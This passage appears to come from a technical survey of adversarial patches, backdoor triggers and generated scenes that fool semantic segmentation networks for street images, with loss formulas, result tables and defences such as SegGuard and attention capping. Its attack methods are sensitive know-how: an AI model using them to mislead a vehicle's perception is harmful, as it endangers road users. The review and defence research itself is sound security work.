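where the $G_i$ are random numbers that keep the search from settling too early. The attacker gradually lowers $\tau$, which pushes the mixture towards a single option. For attacks on objects, the list of positions included random places outside the object. The search chose the object's centre both for turning cars into people and for turning them into road.

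Zhang and colleagues then compared the trigger positions directly. The success rate for turning cars into people was 94 per cent with the trigger at the centre of the car, 93 per cent at a random point on it and 90 per cent at a random point outside it. For turning cars into road, the rates were 94, 89 and 70 per cent. Accuracy on clean images also differs slightly between the positions, which suggests that the researchers trained a new network for each one. If so, the rate fell to 70 per cent even though that network had been trained with triggers outside the car.

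This disagrees with Lan and colleagues, who found no difference between triggers on and off the cars. The triggers may explain the disagreement. BadSeg's trigger for this attack is a partly transparent circle an eighth as wide as the car, whereas Hello Kitty is opaque and always 55 pixels wide. The network may have trouble detecting a small, faint trigger from elsewhere in the image. This wouldn't explain why turning cars into people depends so little on position, and Zhang and colleagues offer no reason for the difference. They also don't say how far outside the car the triggers were, so the 70 per cent can't be compared with any one column of the distance table.

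When the three earlier attacks were retested under the same conditions, the black line at the top of the image succeeded on 18 per cent of the victim pixels, the object-free attack on 79 per cent and Hello Kitty on 83 per cent. The line was probably furthest from the cars, but it also differs from the other triggers in shape, so distance may not be the reason it did worst.

Success also depends heavily on the victim class. With road as the target class, BadSeg relabelled 94 per cent of car pixels, 41 per cent of rider pixels and 1 per cent of train pixels. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low rate for trains to their rarity in the dataset. Results for cars, which are common and large, may therefore overstate how well a distant trigger would work on rarer classes. The rate for riders is far below the 95 per cent that Abbasi and colleagues report for ConSeg on Cityscapes with one of their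 networks, though the datasets, networks and triggers all differ.

In the instance-level attack, the attacker relabels only the car that carries the trigger and leaves the other cars in the image correctly labelled. A network trained on such images learns to change the label of only the marked car, although the Hello Kitty experiments show that a trigger can be made to affect every car in view. In *Object-Level Backdoor Attacks in RGB-T Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Modality Trigger Optimization*, Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the same approach for networks that combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one. They put the trigger on a single object and change only that object's label, because they consider it a weakness that earlier backdoors tended to affect every object of the victim class.

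## Generated attacks that keep the scene recognisable

AdvSPADE generates an entire street scene in which people still recognise the road, the cars and the buildings, but the segmentation network mislabels nearly every pixel. Abbasi and colleagues cite it as an attack that creates "spatially adaptive patches", but it doesn't make patches. "Spatially adaptive" is part of the name of a layer in the network that generates the scene. Later researchers trained generators to make patches, and one group used them against segmentation networks.

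### How a generator turns a label map into a street

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks that compete during training. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator tries to tell these images from real ones. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive a description of what the image should contain. Mirza and Osindero, in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), gave their generator 100 random numbers and the class of a digit, and trained it to draw that digit as if by hand. With $z$ for the random numbers, $y$ for the description and $D$ for the probability that the discriminator gives to an image being real, training looks for

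$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x|y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z|y))\big)\big].$$

The discriminator raises this sum by assigning real images a high probability of being real and generated images a low probability. The generator lowers it by producing images that the discriminator rates as likely to be real.

For a street scene, the description $y$ is a label map that gives the class of every pixel. Park, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Image Synthesis with Spatially-Adaptive Normalization*, found that earlier generators lost part of this map in their normalisation layers. Such a layer subtracts each feature channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose the map is entirely sky, and a convolution turns that label into the value 4 at every position. The mean is also 4, so normalisation leaves only zeros. A map of only grass might give 7 everywhere,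 which also becomes zeros, so the later layers receive the same input for grass and sky. With two classes, some of the information survives. If road and sky each cover half the map and have the values 2 and 4, they become −1 and 1, but so would water at 10 and forest at 20.

Spatially adaptive normalisation (SPADE) puts the labels back after this step. If $h_{c,i,j}$ is the feature in channel $c$ at position $(i,j)$, and $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, the layer's output is

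$$\gamma_{c,i,j}(y)\,\frac{h_{c,i,j}-\mu_c}{\sigma_c} + \beta_{c,i,j}(y).$$

A small network of two convolutions computes the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ from the label map. In the empty-sky example, the normalised features are still zero, but the output is $\beta$, which differs between sky and grass. The generator repeats this at every resolution, so the label map affects both the coarse layout and the details.

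The scale and shift in a SPADE layer depend mostly on the class at a position and hardly at all on where the position is. In *Rethinking Spatially-Adaptive Normalization*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2020) examined a trained SPADE generator and found that the values for a class were nearly identical throughout a region, except near its edges, and barely changed from one image to another. When they replaced the small network with one fixed scale and shift per class, the images were about as good, and the extra computation on the ADE20K scene dataset fell from 235 per cent to 0.07 per cent.

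The label map determines where the road, cars and buildings go, and the random numbers vary their colour and texture. Park and colleagues also trained an encoder that extracts these numbers from a photograph, so the generator can draw one scene in the style of another. To check that the images matched their maps, they ran the segmentation network DRN-D-105 on generated Cityscapes scenes and compared its labels with the original maps, which gave an mIoU of 0.62. An attacker can instead train the generator to make that score as low as possible.

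### The loss that AdvSPADE adds

Shen, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *AdvSPADE*, did this by adding one term to SPADE's training objective. Write $S$ for the segmentation network under attack, which stays fixed, and $f$ for the Dice loss, which is 0 when the predicted and correct maps match and 1 when they have nothing in common. The new term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{ATK} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\log f\big(S(G(z|y)),\,y\big).$$

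Lowering this term raises the Dice loss towards 1. The term is about 2.3 when $f$ is 0.1, about 0.7 when $f$ is 0.5, and zero when every label is wrong. Its slope with respect to $f$ is $-1/f$, so it is steepest while most labels are still correct.

The other terms keep the image realistic. The full objective, with $E$ for the encoder, is

$$\min_{G,E}\Big(\max_{D}\,\mathcal{L}_{GAN} + \lambda_0\mathcal{L}_{FM} + \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{VGG} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{KLD} + \lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{ATK}\Big).$$

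$\mathcal{L}_{GAN}$ trains the generator against AdvSPADE's three discriminators. The next two terms compare the generated image with the original photograph, using features from the discriminators and the VGG classifier. $\mathcal{L}_{KLD}$ keeps the encoder's output close to ordinary random noise. Shen and colleagues gave the attack term a weight of 10 on Cityscapes and 70 on ADE20K.

Leaving out either of the two realism terms that compare the image with the photograph made both the images and the attack worse, although one would expect such terms to limit the attack. On Cityscapes, the success rate fell from 84 per cent to 56 or 58, depending on which term was left out. The terms may simply make training more stable, which is the explanation Shen and colleagues give for one of them.

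To attack a photograph, the attacker runs it through the encoder, gives the encoder's output and the label map to the generator, and replaces the photograph with the generated image. None of the original pixels remain. In one example from ADE20K, a bed has different colours and stripes but is still clearly a bed.

### How completely the labels fail

On images from an ordinary SPADE generator, DRN-D-105 scored an mIoU of 0.62 on Cityscapes and UperNet-101 scored 0.403 on ADE20K. Under attack, these scores fell to 0.01 and 0.011. The two networks scored 0.756 and 0.420 on real photographs, so on Cityscapes the synthesis alone accounts for part of the drop from real photographs.

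Shen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the network mislabels more than 95 per cent of the pixels in an image. By that measure, AdvSPADE succeeded on 84.4 per cent of Cityscapes images and 57.7 per cent of ADE20K images. Most success rates in the patch and backdoor studies are instead percentages of pixels.

The strict threshold affects the comparison with other attacks. FGSM, which changes the image in a single step, lowered the Cityscapes mIoU to 0.009 when it could change each colour value by up to 32. That is slightly lower than AdvSPADE's mIoU, but FGSM succeeded on only 15.6 per cent of images. An mIoU of 0.009 over 19 classes means the class scores add up to about 0.17. If most of that comes from one large class, such as road, more than 5 per cent of the pixels can still be correct, in which case the attack counts as a failure.

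A later, shorter version of the work, *Fooling Semantic Segmentation in One Step via Manipulating Nuisance Factors*, adds running times and two attacks designed for segmentation, DAG and Houdini. The table shows results for DRN-D-105 on Cityscapes. Houdini and both versions of PGD (projected gradient descent) could change each colour value by up to 8.

| Attack | mIoU | Successful images | Time per image |
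|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on photographs | 0.036 | 22.2% | 30 s |
| PGD on ordinary SPADE images | 0.022 | 43.4% | 31 s |
| DAG | 0.014 | 73.8% | 30 s |
| Houdini | 0.013 | 80.4% | 40 s |
| AdvSPADE | 0.010 | 84.4% | 0.25 s |

Shen and colleagues' claim that AdvSPADE raises success by up to 41 points comes from comparing it on SPADE images with a version of PGD that ran for only about a dozen steps. AdvSPADE's advantage over Houdini, which ran for 300 steps, is 4 points. Its clearest advantage is therefore speed, although the timings are hard to reconcile because twelve steps of PGD supposedly took 30 seconds and 300 steps of Houdini only 40.

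Speed matters most if the attacker wants to fool a moving car, and Shen and colleagues say their attack works "online". But a quarter of a second is several frames of video. The generator also needs a label map of the scene, which comes with Cityscapes but isn't available on a live street, and the attacker must be able to replace the entire camera image.

The images also fool networks that weren't used to train the generator, though less completely. On ADE20K, the scores of four other networks fell from between 0.32 and 0.41 to between 0.08 and 0.11. On Cityscapes, four other networks started at 0.53 to 0.55. Shen and colleagues report a typical drop of about 0.15 in one passage and 0.20 in another, so these networks kept well over half of their original score in either case.

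AdvSPADE was also tested against networks trained to withstand PGD. One of them, a version of DRN-D-105, scored 0.033 on AdvSPADE images, compared with 0.325 on photographs altered by PGD. Training only on small pixel changes evidently gives little protection against a redrawn scene.

### Whether people still see the same street

A generated attack is valid only if the image still matches its label map. To check this, Shen and colleagues paired 250 generated images from each dataset with label maps, half of them the wrong ones, and asked paid workers whether each pair matched. Three workers judged each pair, and their majority vote was correct for 94.4 per cent of the Cityscapes pairs and 98.0 per cent of the ADE20K pairs.

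A worker can reject a mismatched map without recognising every object in the picture if the road bends the wrong way or a building is missing. The results therefore support the claim that the scene as a whole stays recognisable, but they could have been the same if a distant pedestrian had become a smudge.

In a second test, workers saw a label map and two images and chose the image that fitted the map better. They preferred AdvSPADE to ordinary SPADE in 68.4 per cent of cases on Cityscapes and 75.2 per cent on ADE20K. In the later version, they chose AdvSPADE over the real photograph 49.2 and 46.6 per cent of the time. Shen and colleagues conclude from this that people can't tell the two apart. But the workers judged how well each image fitted the map, not which one was a photograph. A generated image might do well here because it was generated from the map.

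The generated images seem to lose some realism, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). The distance rose from 62.9 to 67.3 on Cityscapes, and from 33.9 to 53.5 on ADE20K, where the attack term had seven times the weight.

Shen and colleagues describe the changes as ones of colour, lighting and texture, which shouldn't affect a robust network. One of their comparisons suggests that ordinary variation of this kind isn't enough for a successful attack. They adapted an earlier attack by Song and colleagues, which searches for random numbers that produce a misleading style but leaves the SPADE generator unchanged. This lowered the Cityscapes score to 0.461 and succeeded on no images. AdvSPADE did much better because it also changes the generator's weights, which may let it add texture patterns that no real change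 of light or paint would produce.

### Why AdvSPADE says little about patches

AdvSPADE's perturbed region $M$ and fooled region $F$ both cover the whole image, so the attack can't be indirect. Every mislabelled pixel has been redrawn along with all its neighbours, so a network whose labels depended only on the nearest few pixels could fail just as badly as one with a context module. The attack's success is therefore compatible with both a short and a long reach.

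Abbasi and colleagues also say that AdvSPADE targets "specific misclassifications". Shen and colleagues mention that their method could be used this way, but they concentrate on untargeted attacks. To use a poster to make a model label a distant car as road, an attacker would need to perturb only a small region and control which wrong label the model assigns, and AdvSPADE is not an example of either.

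Shen and colleagues' images could still be used to test whether an attack affects distant parts of a scene. When an ordinary SPADE generator and AdvSPADE draw the same label map, the objects line up. A researcher could copy a single building from the AdvSPADE image into the ordinary one and check whether the predicted label of a car across the street changes, which Shen and colleagues did not try.

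*Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) attacks networks that segment laser scans instead of photographs. It uses a diffusion model, which creates an image by removing noise in many small steps, and steers those steps with the gradient of the segmentation loss. The resulting scans can stay statistically close to real ones, but as with AdvSPADE, the attacker controls the entire scene.

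### A generator that does make patches

In *SEGGUARD* (2024), Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse trained generators that output only the patch. The unconditional generator receives 100 random numbers, and the conditional one also receives 19 numbers that select one of the Cityscapes classes. Five to seven layers then enlarge this input step by step into a patch from 64×64 to 256×512 pixels, which the attacker scales to the required size. Neither generator receives the street image, so a patch has to work on any scene.

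In each round of training, the attacker generates a patch, enlarges or shrinks it by up to 20 per cent, pastes it at a random position in a Cityscapes image and runs the segmentation network. The loss is adapted from the Pisa group's, which gives more weight to pixels the network still classifies correctly.

The class input controls what Gittings and colleagues call an insertion attack. To insert vegetation, for example, they set the desired label of every pixel in the image to vegetation and minimise the loss, so false vegetation lowers the loss at any distance from the patch. In their DDRNet example, the false vegetation covers a large region that extends beyond the patch but doesn't fill the image. The patches are bright and colourful, and don't obviously resemble the classes they produce.

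They compared the generators with the Pisa group's method, which optimises the patch's pixels directly. The table gives the mIoU outside the patch for untargeted attacks with patches covering about 9 per cent of the image.

| Network | Random noise | Pixel-optimised patch | Unconditional generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDRNet | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| BiSeNet | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| ICNet | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.49 |

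The generator did far more damage on DDRNet and BiSeNet, and less on ICNet. A second table in the paper gives different scores for what appear to be the same tests, including 0.36 instead of 0.26 for the generator on DDRNet and 0.45 instead of 0.30 for the pixel-optimised patch on ICNet. The order is the same in both tables, but the size of the gaps is uncertain.

Pixel-optimised patches were better for insertion attacks on all three networks. Gittings and colleagues measure these attacks by the IoU of the inserted class, which falls as false pixels accumulate. If an image contains 1,000 pixels of vegetation and the network finds them all but adds 9,000 false ones, the IoU is 0.1. On DDRNet, the average IoU over the 19 classes was 0.16 for pixel-optimised patches, 0.27 for separate generators trained for each class and 0.31 for the single conditional generator. The paper's abstract credits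 the conditional generator with "superior performance" over conventional patches, but it was the unconditional generator that won on two networks.

Direct optimisation could have reached any patch that a generator produces, so the best pixel-optimised patch should be at least as strong as the best generated one. Yet the generated patches were much stronger on DDRNet and BiSeNet, which means direct optimisation evidently missed better patterns of the same size. The Pisa group based its conclusion about local effects on patches directly optimised on these networks, so it may have underestimated what a patch of that size can do. The generated patches caused more errors outside their own area, but an average over all those pixels doesn't show how far away the errors were.

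### Training a network against its own attacker

Gittings and colleagues built the generator mainly to defend against patches. One defence is to train the network on many patched images with the correct labels. This requires new patches as the network changes, and optimising a single patch pixel by pixel can take more than an hour. A trained generator produces one in a single pass. They had already protected image classifiers this way in *Vax-a-Net* (2020), and they describe SegGuard as the first such training method for segmentation.

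SegGuard puts the segmentation network in the place of the discriminator. The generator first trains alone for 20 passes over the data. For the next 50 passes, training alternates between updating the generator to fool the current network and updating the network to resist the current generator. With $A$ for the image after pasting in a patch at position $l$ and scale $t$, the segmentation network minimises

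$$\mathcal{L}_f = \mathcal{L}_B\big(f(x),\,y\big) + \mathcal{L}_B\big(f(A(G(z,c),\,x,\,l,\,t)),\,y\big).$$

The first term preserves accuracy on clean images, and the second trains the network to label patched ones correctly. $\mathcal{L}_B$ is a cross-entropy over only the 10% of pixels with the highest loss, so training focuses on the worst errors wherever they are. The correct map $y$ includes labels for the area behind the patch, so the defended network learns to fill in plausible labels there.

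The table compares undefended networks with two defended versions, one of which was trained against a small five-layer conditional generator and the other against a larger seven-layer one. The last column gives the IoU of the inserted class. Higher values are better throughout the table.

| Network and training | No patch | Pixel-optimised, untargeted | Generated, untargeted | Pixel-optimised, insertion |
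|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDRNet, undefended | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| DDRNet, small generator | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| DDRNet, large generator | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| BiSeNet, undefended | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| BiSeNet, small generator | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| BiSeNet, large generator | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| ICNet, undefended | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
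| ICNet, small generator | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| ICNet, large generator | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

With the large generator, the defence lowered the score on clean images by at most 0.02 and removed most of the damage. The attacker in these tests knew the defended network's weights, so the defence did not rely on secrecy. The defended network also runs as fast as the original, because only the weights differ. Gittings and colleagues adapted two classifier defences that process the image at run time, but these helped much less in most of the tests.

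DDRNet's robustness depended heavily on the generator used in training. The version trained against the small generator resisted generated patches almost completely, but pixel-optimised insertion patches still lowered its score to 0.27. The small generator produces patches of only 64×64 pixels, which are then stretched to several times that size and so contain no fine detail. The network therefore probably never learned to ignore the fine patterns in a pixel-optimised patch. The large generator produces patches close to the final size, and the version trained against it scored 0.74 in the same test.

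### A recent generator tested on classifiers

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tried to make natural-looking patches that cause a network to output a label the attacker chooses. Kazoom, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) presented a version with the same aim at a workshop in March. They tested image classifiers, so their experiments involve no label maps and no separate region to fool.

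The attacker starts with an ordinary picture, called the seed patch, and alters it with a U-Net. One loss pushes the prediction toward the attacker's chosen label, while two others keep the patch close to the seed in its pixels and VGG features. Kazoom and colleagues position the patch using Grad-CAM, which maps how much each part of an image increases a classifier's score for a given class. They compute this map on a substitute classifier and place the patch at its peak.

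The preprint describes the system as a conditional GAN, but its training algorithm has no discriminator, and the generator receives only the seed patch. The chosen class influences the generator through the loss and the placement of the patch. The preprint also describes the attack as black-box, but the algorithm updates the generator with the gradient of a loss that depends on a classifier's output. The preprint doesn't explain how an attacker would obtain that gradient without access to the classifier under attack.

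With patches covering about 8 per cent of an ImageNet photograph, the attack succeeded more than 99.5 per cent of the time on all six classifiers when Grad-CAM chose the position. At random positions, success ranged from 9 to 88 per cent. The 88 per cent is for the transformer ViT-B/16, but an appendix gives 98 per cent for what seems to be the same test, so the effect of position on that network is unclear. Position had a large effect on most of the other classifiers. A patch that depends this much on its position is unlikely to work from across the street.

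Kazoom and colleagues also ran a classifier on the patches alone, and it gave the chosen label to more than 99 per cent of the larger ones with Grad-CAM placement, although the appendix defines this measure differently. If the patches were tested alone, they work partly by containing features of the chosen class, which is enough to change the single label of a photograph. A segmentation network might give the chosen label to the patch's own pixels and leave the rest of the map unchanged.

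### What a generator adds to a patch attack

A generator is faster only once it has been trained. Gittings and colleagues trained each one for 20 passes over the Cityscapes training images, so an attacker who needs only one poster saves no time. A generator becomes worthwhile when someone needs many patches, as a defender does when training a segmentation model. Its patches also vary, since new random numbers give a new patch and a conditional generator covers all 19 classes.

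Whether a generated patch looks natural depends on the generator's losses and inputs. SegGuard has no loss that makes its patches look natural, and they are conspicuous. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which attacks traffic-sign recognition, gives its U-Net random noise, a texture and the masked photograph of the sign. With these inputs, the patch can match the colours and lighting around it, and different noise produces different patches for the same sign.

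There appears to be no published test of how a generated patch affects pixels at a known distance from it. SegGuard comes closest. Its scores exclude the pixels under the patch, but they combine pixels right beside it with pixels across the street. Gittings and colleagues name Mirsky's remote patch as future work. *OmniPatch*, from March 2026, still describes research on practical patches against segmentation as scarce.

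The most interesting generator to test at a distance would be one that takes the street image as input. Shrestha and colleagues' single-image patches affected more of the vehicle than their universal ones, but each had to be optimised separately. A generator that takes the street image could produce a patch for each new frame in one pass, and a roadside screen could in principle display it. SegGuard's generators can't do this because they don't take the scene as input, and the generator in *The Outline of Deception* takes only the sign that carries the patch.

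## How much depends on the network's architecture

In Nakka and Salzmann's tests, noise at least 100 pixels from the traffic changed the labels of most of the traffic on PSANet and none of it on a plain FCN. Both are convolutional networks. Many newer segmentation networks are transformers, which gather context throughout the network instead of in one module near the end. If a patch affects distant pixels through context, transformers should be easier to attack from a distance. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* that a patch in the corner of an image could determine most of the label map on some transformers. But the networks they compared differ in more than their use of attention.

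### How one token can dominate the rest

A transformer cuts the image into squares, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. In an attention layer, every token produces a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another's key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of key $j$ for query $i$, the weight is

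$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

The layer then computes new features for token $i$ by averaging all the values with these weights.

A 512×512 image gives 32×32 = 1,024 tokens. If every score is 0, each token has a weight of 1/1,024, or about 0.1 per cent, and the layer averages the whole image. If a patch covers one token and raises its score to $s$, while the other scores stay at 0, that token's weight becomes $e^s/(e^s+1023)$, which is 13 per cent for a score of 5, 52 per cent for 7 and 96 per cent for 10. At a score of 10, nearly everything that the layer passes to a car's token comes from the patch, which is no longer diluted as it would be under plain averaging. The formula doesn't include distance, so the patch can have this effect from anywhere in the image, unless the network has learned to give nearby tokens higher scores.

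To affect the whole image, the patch must get a high score from most queries at once. According to *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022), this can happen when a layer's queries lie close together, its keys do too, and there is a wide gap between the two clusters. A patch that moves its own key towards the queries then becomes the best match for most of them. In a simulation with artificial tokens, smaller changes were enough when the tokens had more dimensions, when the layer's weights were larger, and when the inputs were further from zero on average.

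Ordinary attacks tend to miss this route. The slope of a weight $w$ with respect to its own score is $w(1-w)$, which is only about 0.001 at the start of the example above, so a slightly higher score seems to gain the attacker almost nothing. In trained transformers, Lovisotto and colleagues found that the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. Their attack, Attention-Fool, therefore adds a term that rewards a high average score before the softmax. With $i^*$ for the patch's token and $n$ for the number of queries, the term for one layer is

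$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} s_{j i^*}.$$

Lovisotto and colleagues tested the attack on DETR, an object detector that puts a transformer on top of a convolutional network. The patch was 64 pixels square, less than 0.64 per cent of the image, and sat near the top left corner. With a ResNet-101 backbone (the part of a network that extracts features), detection accuracy fell from 54 to 32 with an ordinary loss and to 2 with the attention term added. With a ResNet-50 backbone, it fell from 53 to 35 with the ordinary loss and to 21 with the attention term. They ignored any box that lay mostly under the patch, so most of the missing objects were elsewhere in the image.

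Unlike Mirsky's patches, these stayed within the valid range of colours. They are good evidence that attention can spread a small patch's effect far across the image. But the attacker only wanted DETR to miss objects, which is easier than giving distant pixels a chosen label.

### A patch in the corner of the image

Yuan and colleagues gave the attacker that harder task, mainly on ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes. They put a 150 by 150 pixel patch in the lower right corner and optimised it separately for each image over 400 rounds, clipping the colours to the valid range. The patch covers about 9 per cent of a 512 by 512 pixel image, a common size for this dataset.

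The attacker wanted one of two false label maps. In the Permute setting, every class in the image becomes a randomly chosen class that doesn't occur there, so the outlines stay the same but all the labels are wrong. In the Strip setting, the map consists of horizontal stripes of absent classes, unrelated to the scene. The table gives the mIoU between the network's output and the attacker's map, so here a higher score means a more successful attack.

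| Network | Backbone | Attention | Permute | Strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet | ConvNeXt | None | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| FCN | ResNet-101 | None | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| FPN | PoolFormer | None | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| UPerNet | Swin | Local | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| SeMask | Swin | Local | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Nonlocal | ResNet-50 | Global | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| SegFormer | MiT | Global | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Segmenter | ViT | Global | 0.75 | 0.64 |
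| UPerNet | DeiT | Global | 0.79 | 0.85 |

With global attention, each token can use information from the whole image. Swin uses local attention, which is limited to small windows within each layer. The windows shift between layers so that information can still spread.

The 0.85 in the last row is the clearest demonstration so far that a patch with valid colours can control distant labels. Reaching that score requires most of the stripes at the top of the image, far from the patch, to also take the labels the attacker chose. The attack was digital, though, and each patch had to work on only one image.

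A network with a low score in the upper rows can still mislabel the street, even if it doesn't draw the attacker's stripes. Yuan and colleagues also measured the share of correct pixels outside the patch for four of the networks. On UPerNet with Swin, this share fell from 82 to 42 per cent in the Permute setting, although the attacker's map scored only about 0.2. The newly wrong pixels cover roughly four times the area of the patch on a 512-pixel image. There are no such figures for the networks without attention, so the table shows that an attacker has less control over them, but not how far the damage spreads.

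Yuan and colleagues then tested the patch in different positions on SegFormer. The Permute score was 0.47 to 0.49 in the four corners, 0.52 in the centre and 0.50 at random positions. The Strip score was 0.39 to 0.40 in the corners, 0.47 in the centre and 0.43 at random positions. In a 512-pixel square image, the average pixel is about 200 pixels from the middle of a central patch and about 300 from the middle of a corner patch. Increasing the average distance by half therefore lowered the scores by only 0.03 to 0.08. Lovisotto and colleagues suggest that position matters more for convolutional networks, where a central patch could have a larger effect than one in a corner. Yuan and colleagues didn't repeat the test on a network without attention, so their main comparison may use the position where a patch works best against such networks.

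### Whether attention explains the difference

Three rows of the table use the same UPerNet head, the part that turns features into labels, on different backbones. The head therefore can't explain the differences between their scores, but several other factors could. ConvNeXt and Swin are the most similar pair. Zhang and colleagues point out that both favour local patterns and process the image at several scales, although ConvNeXt uses convolutions and Swin uses windowed attention. The score rises from 0.06 with ConvNeXt to 0.21 with Swin. The difference between Swin and DeiT is much larger, but DeiT also uses one scale instead of several, so this can't be attributed to global attention alone.

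Another useful comparison is between FCN and Nonlocal, which adds global attention to the features of a convolutional network. Nonlocal scored 0.40 and FCN scored 0.07, but Nonlocal's backbone has 50 layers and FCN's has 101. PoolFormer, which replaces a transformer's attention with pooling, scored only 0.10, though its head differs from those of the transformers in the table.

Training could matter as much as architecture. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, notes that early claims about their robustness often compared large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), Bai and colleagues matched the size and training of the two kinds of network in 2021 and found no difference in their resistance to several attacks, including patches. Bai and colleagues tested classifiers,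 so their result doesn't contradict that of Yuan and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues took their training settings from a standard toolkit and don't report trying to match them across backbones.

Attention may also have the opposite effect on classifiers. Yuan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that local attention makes classifiers less robust than global attention when noise covers the whole image. They suggest that a classifier with global attention can use undamaged evidence from other parts of the image. A segmentation network has to label every pixel, so if it can use evidence from elsewhere in the image, a patch can also affect the labels of distant pixels.

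In *Benchmarking the Spatial Robustness of DNNs via Natural and Adversarial Localized Corruptions*, Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2025) compare a broader set of 14 networks on Cityscapes. They confined the attacker's noise to one area and measured accuracy outside it. After each attack, they ran another from the same area, aimed only at the pixels that were still correct, and counted a pixel as robust only if it survived every attempt. This tests reach better than a single attack, which may leave distant pixels correct because changing nearby ones takes priority in the optimisation. The transformers were highly vulnerable, while the convolutional networks held up better. When part of the image had natural corruption instead, the transformers held up better.

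Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues blame global attention for vulnerability to patches, but the networks they compare differ in training as well as architecture. In the study by Shekhar and colleagues, a patch optimised for SegFormer lowered its mIoU from 0.81 to 0.45. Most of the convolutional networks had much smaller drops, but one, BiSeNetV2, had a larger drop.

### Putting a limit on attention

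Better evidence comes from changing the attention in a network and leaving the rest of its design alone, which Yuan and colleagues did when they built a defence. Its main part limits every attention weight to a maximum $T$. Before the softmax, it replaces each score $s$ with

$$s' = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s}{1+|s|}+1\right)\log\!\left((N-1)\frac{T}{1-T}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens. The fraction $s/(1+|s|)$ always lies between −1 and 1, so $s'$ lies between 0 and the logarithm. With 1,024 tokens and $T = 0.3$, the value they chose, the logarithm is about 6.1. In the earlier example, a patch token could take 96 per cent of the attention. Now it can take at most 30 per cent, even if all the other scores are at their minimum.

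The second part of the defence randomly deletes each attention weight with a probability of one half, during both training and inference. On SegFormer, the cap alone lowered the Permute score from 0.49 to 0.34. Random deletion alone lowered it only to 0.47, and adding it to the cap improved the result by less than a point. Each cell in the table gives the undefended score, then the score with the full defence.

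| Network | Clean mIoU | Permute | Strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlocal, ResNet-50 | 0.421 → 0.420 | 0.40 → 0.15 | 0.29 → 0.07 |
| SegFormer, MiT | 0.483 → 0.483 | 0.49 → 0.34 | 0.40 → 0.23 |
| Segmenter, ViT | 0.497 → 0.491 | 0.70 → 0.54 | 0.61 → 0.46 |
| UPerNet, DeiT | 0.454 → 0.447 | 0.79 → 0.52 | 0.85 → 0.48 |
| SeMask, Swin | 0.494 → 0.486 | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.26 → 0.15 |
| UPerNet, Swin | 0.476 → 0.468 | 0.23 → 0.14 | 0.17 → 0.10 |

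(Some undefended scores differ between Yuan and colleagues' own tables. The largest gap is in Nonlocal's Strip score, which is 0.39 in one and 0.29 in another.)

The defence lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one point and weakened the attack on every network, so a good part of the patch's effect evidently depends on attention. Against an untargeted attack on Cityscapes with a 100×100-pixel patch, the defence raised SegFormer's mIoU from 0.24 to 0.33, compared with 0.79 on clean images. An advanced form of adversarial training gave about the same protection but took roughly three times as long to train.

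But even with the cap, the label maps were mostly wrong on some networks. On SegFormer in the Permute setting, the cap raised the share of correct pixels outside the patch only from 8 to 14 per cent. It made it harder for the attacker to choose the labels, but did little to preserve the correct ones.

One reason may be that the cap applies to each token separately, while a patch can cover many. A patch 150 pixels wide in the corner of a 512-pixel image covers 81 whole tokens, each 16 pixels wide. If all of them reached the maximum score and the rest stayed at the minimum, they would still receive 97 per cent of the attention. Random deletion has the same weakness, since it leaves about half of the patch's tokens in place each time. A cap on the total weight of any one region would address this, but Yuan and colleagues didn't try one.

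They did design two attacks specifically against their defence, but on UPerNet with DeiT these reached Permute scores of only 0.37 and 0.39, compared with 0.52 for the standard attack. Each adds a term to the standard attack, and an attacker can always leave out a term that doesn't help, so a well-tuned version should have done at least as well. AutoAttack, the strongest general-purpose attack in their tests, reached 0.60. An attacker who knows about the defence could therefore probably do better than the table suggests.

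### One patch for several architectures

Patches generally don't transfer well between segmentation networks of any kind, whereas a patch made for one transformer might work on others if attention were a weakness they all shared. Xiao, Deng and colleagues had already observed in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (2018) that altered images which fooled one segmentation network barely affected others, although such transfer is common among classifiers.

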